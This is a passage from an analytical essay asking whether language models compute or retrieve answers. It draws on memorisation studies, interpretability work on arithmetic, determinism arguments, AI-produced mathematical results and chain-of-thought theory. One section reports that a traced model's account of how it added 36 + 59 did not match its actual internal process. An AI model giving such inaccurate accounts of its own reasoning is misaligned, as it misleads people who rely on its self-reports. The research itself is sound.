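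This is a good answer to someone who offers a definition, but Copeland and Proudfoot, whose view McDermott (2013) discusses in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, think that Turing never offered one. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks, so a machine that cannot exist is no counterexample. Whatever Turing meant, a real system's size helps show how it works. A system that fits inside a building and can hold an hour's open conversation is not looking up whole conversations. Dowe and Hájek proposed adding a size limit to the test, so that a program could pass only by compressing what it contains about the world. Block had already responded to a similar amendment by arguing that anyone who makes it has accepted his main point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

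McDermott, the computer scientist who had complained about the program loop named UNDERSTAND, disputes the comparison with a toaster. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that modeled a human mind, fixed rules for transforming programs could turn it into a table, in effect by computing every reply in advance, as programmers do with some values to speed up ordinary software. No team of clever people would have thought up the replies, so they would not reflect anyone else's intelligence. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table any mental states we would grant the original program. A defender of Block could answer that any thinking took place while the rules were producing the table, and that using the table only retrieves the results. Even on that view, someone or something had to work the answers out. For a language model, the question is whether any of that work happens after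 the user asks.

### Counting the bits

Possible questions are easier to count in addition than in conversation. There are about 10^24 pairs of twelve-digit numbers. Each sum has up to thirteen digits and takes about 41 bits to store (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so a complete table would need about 4 × 10^25 bits. Storing a + b and b + a only once would halve this to about 2 × 10^25.

To find out how much a model can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random tokens. In random data there is no pattern to learn, so a network can predict its training sequences better than chance only by storing something about them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes it worth 11 bits, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. The researchers then calculated how many bits someone who had the trained network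 would still need in order to write the sequence down:

stored bits = 704 − Σ (−log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to each correct token, and the sum runs over the 64 tokens. If the network gave every correct token a probability of one half, the sum would be 64, and the network would store 640 of the 704 bits.

The total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off as the researchers enlarged the training set. They took the highest total as the network's capacity, which came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would store at most about 4 × 10^12 bits. The table of sums is some ten trillion times that size.

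The estimate comes from networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial model, and nobody has shown that it holds at a trillion. It is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and suggests a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data approach on another family of small networks and gets only about 0.8. None of this affects the conclusion about the table. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if a model could use all 16 bits for storage, a trillion parameters would hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

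So a model that reliably adds twelve-digit numbers chosen at random is not looking up whole sums. The count rules out little else. The model may have memorised some sums that are common in its training text. It may use a crude shortcut, such as adding only the leading digits to get an answer of about the right size. It may also combine a small table with a procedure, as children do when they add in columns. They need to remember only the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, which take about 500 bits, and the rule for carrying. Column addition works out a long sum by looking up short ones, so a model that is found to store something may still be working out its answers.

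A similar calculation applies to text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens, far too little to keep most of the text. In their experiments with ordinary web text, networks memorised individual passages until they were nearly full. When trained on still more text, the networks began to do better on passages they had never seen. One theory the researchers report is that a network has to use what the examples have in common when it can no longer store them separately.

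### Books inside the parameters

A novel is small compared with that capacity. As plain text, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* takes about 4 million bits, and a model with 70 billion parameters would have room for about 250 billion. Some models do contain books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested fourteen models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

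The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the continuation gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token continuation has a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.001. By this measure, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But the passages it had memorised covered about 96% of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was below 0.4%.

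The researchers also had the model write out *Harry Potter* from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used a search method that always keeps the most likely continuations, so the output involved no randomness. Their code had to supply the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text, but otherwise the model continued from its own output. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the 304-page book, where 1 would be a perfect copy. For this output, the model did store the answer and then retrieve it.

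To check that the method was not counting good guesses as memorized text, the researchers ran it on books published after the model's training data ended. In one of these books, no passage reached a probability of 10^-15, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. A capable model can write fluent English in the style of an unfamiliar novel, but it has practically no chance of guessing the same 50 tokens.

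A model can reproduce a shorter passage without having memorised it, because many sentences have only one likely ending. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and for about 1.84% of similar passages written after that data was collected, so about a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation were ordinary predictability.

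Their remedy is to base the threshold on the unseen passages. Suppose a researcher has 999 unseen passages and accepts a 1% risk of wrongly calling a passage memorised. To count as memorised, the tested passage must then have a higher probability under the model than the tenth most probable unseen one. For 50-token passages from books, this method gave thresholds as low as 10^-27. Training can therefore clearly raise the probability Llama 3.1 70B gives a sentence without the model ever producing it, however often someone asks.

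Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage whose continuation a model had no chance of producing exactly under the settings used, but an 86% chance of producing with at most five small edits. Searching for exact copies would therefore understate how much the model had stored, while counting ten-token matches would overstate it.

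### Altered problems

If a model has only stored the answer to a question, it should do worse when the question is changed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, tested this on school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tried them on 25 models of the time. Scores usually fell somewhat when the numbers changed. The small drops are weak evidence of stored answers, because a model that got 90 of the 100 original questions right could easily have scored three points higher or lower by luck.

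Adding an irrelevant remark had a stronger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Such additions lowered scores by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A model that had retrieved a stored answer to the original problem would have given the original number, which was still correct. The models that subtracted five instead computed a new answer by a poor rule, roughly "use every number in the text".

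Later tests show a similar weakness on harder material. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) rewrote 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Scores fell by about 16% for o1-mini and 13% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and some of the mistakes came from applying the original method anyway. The scores may have fallen partly because the new problems were harder. A model that has memorised a method, rather than an answer, still has to compute the result when it applies that method to new numbers, even if it chose the method out of habit. Language models also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is further evidence that they can work out answers, because the contest sets new problems each year.

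The altered puzzles that Keller and Eisenmann discuss concern what people believe. In the usual version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 could answer this correctly. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and the model still often answered as if the label had fooled her. It seemed to be repeating the standard answer to the original puzzle. But Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappeared when the text spelled out what the change implied, for example that a person can see through a transparent bag. In those cases, the models could follow the person's beliefs but had failed to infer what the change implied. Wrong answers to the altered puzzle alone therefore do not show whether a model repeated a stored answer or missed such an implication.

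### Arithmetic inside a network

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a very small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 goes once round the clock and ends at 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

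The network first memorised the answers to its training pairs, soon getting every one right but doing badly on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training on the same pairs, it began to get nearly all of the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It could not have stored the answers to those other pairs because it had never seen them.

By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into positions on several circles, using sines and cosines, and combined the positions of a and b by the formulas taught in school trigonometry. It then gave each possible answer c a score that was, in simplified form,

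score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, five in the main network they studied. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the bracket is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, the highest possible value. For any other c the cosines are lower. When the researchers removed these particular waves from the network's calculations, it could no longer add, while removing the others did no harm.

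The network had more than 200,000 parameters, and the whole table of answers would have needed only about 90,000 bits. It had enough room to store the table, so its capacity alone would not have shown that it had found a rule. However, the researchers had deliberately used a training setting that keeps parameters small, which favours compact rules over stored lists. The network also did only one task, which makes it very different from a chatbot.

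Language models do arithmetic in a messier way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how four of them, including Llama 3 8B, answered short problems such as 226 − 68. An 8-billion-parameter model is also large enough to store the answers, since a table of all the sums of numbers below a thousand would need about 11 million bits and the model has room for thousands of times that. But the researchers found that a small share of the neurons, the network's individual computing units, did most of the calculation, using neither a table nor a textbook method. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 8. Each raises the scores of all the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics",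 meaning rules of thumb. When they switched off the neurons relevant to a given problem, accuracy fell.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in similar models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The models represented numbers as points on a helix, a spiral whose circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and appeared to add by combining positions on it, much as Nanda's network did. This account and Nikankin's may describe the same machinery at different levels of detail, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 picks out one position on the ten-number circle. In either case the model computes the answer from parts, though its method is not one taught in schools and can give wrong answers.

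### Tracing 36 + 59 and the capital of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the most detailed picture of a commercial model. The researchers built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of components that are easier to interpret, such as one that is active for "Texas". For a given prompt, they traced which components influenced which others, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding activity in the real model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the substitute captures only part of what the model does.

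When the model calculated 36 + 59, the researchers found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the final digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95. The researchers describe the component for the final digits as a lookup table, and it was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a list of journal citations in which the model had to work out a year from a volume number. The model seems to have stored this fact about 6 and 9 and to reuse it wherever it applies. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so asking it would not have revealed any of this.

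Recalling facts can involve the same mixture, as in the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Anthropic researchers checked that the model used Texas as an intermediate step by suppressing the "Texas" activity and putting in the activity they had recorded for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. If it had stored "Austin" as a single answer to the whole question, the change should not have produced another state's capital.

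The model must still have stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, since neither can be worked out from the question. It worked out the connection between them. The researchers also found a weaker path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that didn't pass through Texas, so for this question the model used both a stored association and a two-step inference together.

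## Answers fixed by programming, training or determinism

Even if a model works out its answers, they may have been determined in advance by its programmers, by the text it learned from, or by cause and effect inside the machine. These are separate claims, and they partly conflict, because the more a model's behaviour comes from its training data, the less its programmers decided.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

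In a note she added to an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. She did not think its results would be trivial. In the same note, she set out step by step how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. Elsewhere in her notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. In her view, though, the credit for such results would belong to the people who gave the orders.

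In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing responded to the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by his teachers. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mostly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to him rather than to the machine, and he pointed out that they could say the same of a surprise that came from a book or another person.

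A machine's ability to surprise people is weak evidence of originality, since a faulty kettle can also surprise its owner. Turing had a stronger argument. He traced the view that machines cannot surprise us to the mistaken assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Chess players know the rules of the game without knowing whether White can always force a win. Similarly, programmers can know every instruction they gave a machine without knowing what it will do.

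Turing also proposed building a machine that learns. Instead of programming an adult mind, engineers would program something like a child's and educate it with rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it. Developers now train language models in much this way, which makes Lovelace's sentence harder to apply, because nobody ordered a model to connect "Australia" with "Canberra". A defender of the objection could stretch "order" to cover the instruction to adjust the parameters until the predictions improve, but the sentence would then also be true of a child whose parents sent her to school.

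### The Lovelace test

In 2001 the computer scientists Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned the objection into a test. They meant it to replace the Turing test, which they thought a program could pass by trickery. A machine passes if it produces some output by a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware accidents, and if its designer, given as much time as necessary, cannot explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers*, a May 2025 opinion piece in Mind Matters, claims that no AI system has passed and that the transformer design behaves entirely as its designers expected.

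Whether that is right depends on what counts as an explanation. Designers can explain anything a language model writes in general terms: training set the parameters, the network multiplied them by the input, and the code drew a token. If that is enough, nothing that works by natural causes could pass, including a human brain once neuroscientists understood it well enough. If the designers must explain why the model gave this answer and not another, they usually can't, as the Anthropic researchers found with most of the prompts they tried to trace. By that standard, models may pass even with ordinary writing, such as a dull limerick.

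It is also odd to judge a machine by what its designer fails to understand. Suppose a model writes an ingenious proof that baffles its designers, who later get better tools and can follow every step. The proof and the process behind it have not changed, but a machine that seemed to pass the test now fails it. Poor record-keeping could also help a machine pass, by making its output harder for the designer to explain. The test mainly measures the observer's knowledge, so neither result is strong evidence about whether the machine originated anything.

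### The same input and the same random numbers

A process is deterministic if its starting state and its inputs fix everything it does. In principle, a language model is deterministic even when it samples. When a model answers the earlier question about the capital of Australia at temperature 1, the code picks a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, it chooses "Canberra" if the number is below 0.95, "Sydney" if it is between 0.95 and 0.99, and "Melbourne" if it is higher. The number usually comes from a formula that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who runs the same parameters on the same text with the same seed should get the same answer. At temperature zero, the seed makes no difference because the code always takes the token with the highest score.

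In practice, identical requests at temperature zero often produce different answers. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

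The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A server handles requests in batches, and in ordinary software the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is selected, so the wording of an answer can depend on how busy the server is. He and colleagues rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all thousand answers came out the same.

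The varying answers were thus as determined as the identical ones, and factors outside the request helped determine them. A critic who calls the machine deterministic is right, or nearly right. But to conclude that it does not think, the critic must also hold that a deterministic process cannot be thinking.

If engineers replaced the formula that generates a model's random numbers with a detector that counts radioactive decays, the model's answers would no longer be predetermined, because on the usual interpretation of quantum physics nothing fixes in advance when an atom will decay. Yet hardly anyone would say that the detector had enabled the machine to think. If the machine with the detector doesn't think, something other than determinism must explain why, and the same explanation probably applies to the machine without the detector.

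Randomness does have a practical use, because it makes a system try different things. Turing's example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try the numbers in order from 51 or at random, and either method eventually leads to 81. The random search is sometimes quicker, but it doesn't involve more thinking.

The same premise causes trouble for people:

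1. If a system's earlier state and its inputs fix everything it does, the system does not think.
2. The earlier state of a person's brain and its inputs fix everything it does.
3. Therefore people do not think.

Almost everyone rejects (3), so they must reject (1) or (2). Nobody knows whether (2) is true. But if quantum events in the brain make it false, the brain is only in the same position as the machine with the detector. A critic might instead say that people have a free will that physics does not describe. That would be a real difference between people and machines, but the critic would have to argue that people have such a will, and the fact that computers are deterministic doesn't show this. Many philosophers reject (1) instead, because they hold that people can think and decide for reasons even if everything they do has a cause. Ordinary judgments fit this view. If a careful student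 works out that 17 × 24 is 408 and would get the same answer again in the same circumstances, nobody takes her reliability as a sign that she isn't thinking.

Calling an answer "pre-determined" also confuses being fixed with being known. The 10^30th digit of π is fixed, but nobody knows what it is, and finding out would take either the full calculation or the work of discovering a shortcut. There were always infinitely many prime numbers, but Euclid still had to think to prove it. If someone has already worked out an answer and stored it, as in Block's conversation machine, then giving the answer is only retrieval, but determinism alone doesn't mean that anyone has worked it out.

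### Recombination and new results

Mind Matters also makes an objection based on training data, arguing that a language model does not generate new ideas because it "merely recombines known ones". But recombining is a large part of what mathematicians do, since most steps in a proof use rules and results that other people established. The objection holds only if everything the model produces was already in its training data.

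A text can contain a result by stating it, or only in the sense that the result follows from what the text states. Axioms contain their theorems in the second sense, so if that kind of containment ruled out originality, the mathematicians who proved those theorems would not have been original either. It is easier to test whether the training data states a result, because researchers can give a model questions that nobody had answered when the data was collected.

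The Mind Matters piece itself proposed such a test in May 2025. It called the solution of long-standing open problems in mathematics a "true, inarguable benchmark of creativity" and said that no AI had independently solved a major one. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof came from the company's own evaluation of the model. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself and failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that he was impressed.

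One of the ten further results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, from a model called Astra, shows how old ideas can yield a new theorem. Mathematicians use structures called groups to study symmetry, and they had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. The paper establishes that at least one group is not sofic. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combines ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, found the result less novel than it had first seemed. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

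Both assessments can be right. The ingredients had been published about ten and seven years earlier, but nobody had used them to settle the question. The theorem was therefore not in the training data, though its parts may have been. Another mathematician, Stephen Miller, objected to the proof of a different result, about packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. He said the proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. If Miller is right, the model reused an old argument to get a better estimate than anyone had before, and the paper failed to credit him.

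Scientific American attributes such results to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, and denies that the models make any profound intellectual leap. That may be fair, since none of these proofs founded a new branch of mathematics. But a critic who requires such a leap is no longer claiming that the answers were in the training data, and is setting a standard that most mathematicians never meet.

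### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

OpenAI chose the problems it announced in May and August, and it had no obligation to report its failures. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, ran a test with problems chosen by Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by Erdős. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom selected 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

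The first problem in the catalogue, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, only mathematical software and a stored collection of papers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the collection held 476,000 papers, none later than 2022. To succeed, the model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then confirmed that the proof was valid and proved exactly the statement Epoch AI had set. The Lean statement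 itself might still differ from what Erdős meant. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing collection maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, in 15 hours and for $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which do not count towards the score, Astra solved three more, including a disproof of the conjecture about sums. It solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one of three, so success on a hard problem depends partly on luck. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, and most of the problems remained unsolved.

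No solution to any of the 68 was known in August 2026, and the training data of the models tested ended before that, so these five answers cannot have been in the data. The low score is also evidence against strong claims about the models' abilities, and Epoch AI calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". The score may understate those abilities, though, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job of its own. The disproof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because the Lean version also had to include a proof of a deep theorem, while the prose version needed only a citation.

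By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it considered significant, so 372 divided by 4,000 is not the model's success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

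Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If they are right, the model did more than answer questions that people set. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

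About 42% of the main results come with a computer-checked Lean proof, and OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, some of which may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's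 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A Lean proof can be valid and still leave questions open. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. A proof checker cannot settle that dispute because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not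 where the ideas came from.

Experts are still examining the most recent claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely trusted assumption about how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. The Lean proof is public, and its examiners include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis. The group stressed in an open letter, described in SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, that its involvement does not certify the result. OpenAI also claims a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics. The company had not released it, and five physicists were still deciding what to do with it.

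Few people can yet say how many of the 722 manuscripts are both correct and important. But a critic who claims that the model only repeated its training data would now have to explain the problems on Bloom's list. An outsider chose them for their difficulty before the release, and in August nobody had solved any of them.

### The disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so claimed discoveries there are harder to assess. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

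About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic's staff gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeated DNA and the additional protein that go with it, according to the company's account in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

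When Anthropic made the announcement, no outside scientists had reviewed the paper, and nobody knew what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. He told the New York Times that he had shared his research with Claude, in a report that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, and that it used the same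 experimental data that Claude is supposed to have found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

If Mestre's account of his own work is right, his group made the discovery before Claude did, whatever Anthropic did with his drafts. But that would not show that Claude retrieved the result. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and if the drafts never reached the training data, the agents had to find the pattern in the DNA, as his group had done. Outsiders cannot check whether the drafts reached the training data, because they cannot inspect Anthropic's training records.

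## Thinking as reasoning in steps

Premise (4) includes the claim that AI systems do not think. Whether that is true depends on what the critic means by "thinking".

For Seitz, thinking means being conscious of one's thoughts. A woman thinking about dinner is aware of the thought but not of the brain processes that produce it. Seitz calls those processes nonconscious cognition, and he includes the memory of one's birthplace in that category until one recalls it.

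In everyday use, "thinking" often means deliberate reasoning, or working towards an answer in steps that use the results of earlier steps, as someone does when planning a train journey with two changes. Some writers apply the word much more widely, to almost any internal process that uses information. James Somers, in a New Yorker essay that the computer scientist Cal Newport discusses in *When it Comes to AI*, takes thinking to be the use of a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen.

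Researchers can test for information processing by looking inside a model, and language models clearly do it, as with the model that used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. But this is an easy standard to meet, since a satnav also processes information when it predicts an arrival time from a model of the roads. Researchers can also test for deliberate reasoning by setting problems that require several steps, changing one of the steps, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

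There is no agreed test for awareness. We judge that other people are aware from what they tell us and because they are built like us, but a language model's reports of awareness, like its reports of pain, may only imitate its training text. Seitz adds that experiments show consciousness to be necessary for logical reasoning in humans, but even if it is, it may not be necessary in machines. People need conscious attention to solve an algebraic equation, while Seitz's pocket calculator solves one without it. A critic who defines thinking as Seitz does may be right that AI systems don't think, but we can infer little from this about which problems they can solve.

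### What written steps add

A question's tokens pass through the same few dozen layers before the model gives its first output, however long the question is. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A model that answers immediately can therefore carry out many calculations at the same time, but only a limited number in sequence, with each depending on the one before.

This is enough for some problems. To find out whether a row contains an even number of 1s, a network can take in the whole row and count. But if someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time and writes down the swaps, the obvious way to find out where each cup ends up is to go through the list in order. A team of helpers could work faster by dividing up the list and combining their results in pairs, but a longer list would still need more rounds of combining. Most experts believe no method can handle lists of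 every length in a fixed number of rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it helps a model to write intermediate tokens before answering. The benefit depends on how many it writes relative to n, the length of the question.

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
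| About log n | about 10 | At most, problems that need very little working memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems in the class P |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map are both in P.

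The proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's moves. The token records what the machine wrote and which state it entered, and the network looks back through these records to find out what is on the current square of the tape. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. Then, leaving out small factors,

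TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If t is a power of n, so is t² + n², and this is why polynomially many steps give exactly P.

The theorem is about idealised transformers. Their text can grow as long as the problem requires, and the numbers they compute with gain digits as the text grows. Each attention unit, the part that looks back at earlier tokens, gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and ignores the others. The proof also needs small changes to the standard design. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The limits on models that answer at once depend on unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that anyone could afford to run a large model for so many steps. The growing digits may be the least important of these assumptions because, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026),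 Li and colleagues showed that written steps also help models of fixed precision with inherently serial problems, which would otherwise need many more layers.

The fixed number of layers in a transformer therefore does not imply that it cannot reason in long chains. Experiments are needed to measure how well real models do this.

### The Tower of Hanoi

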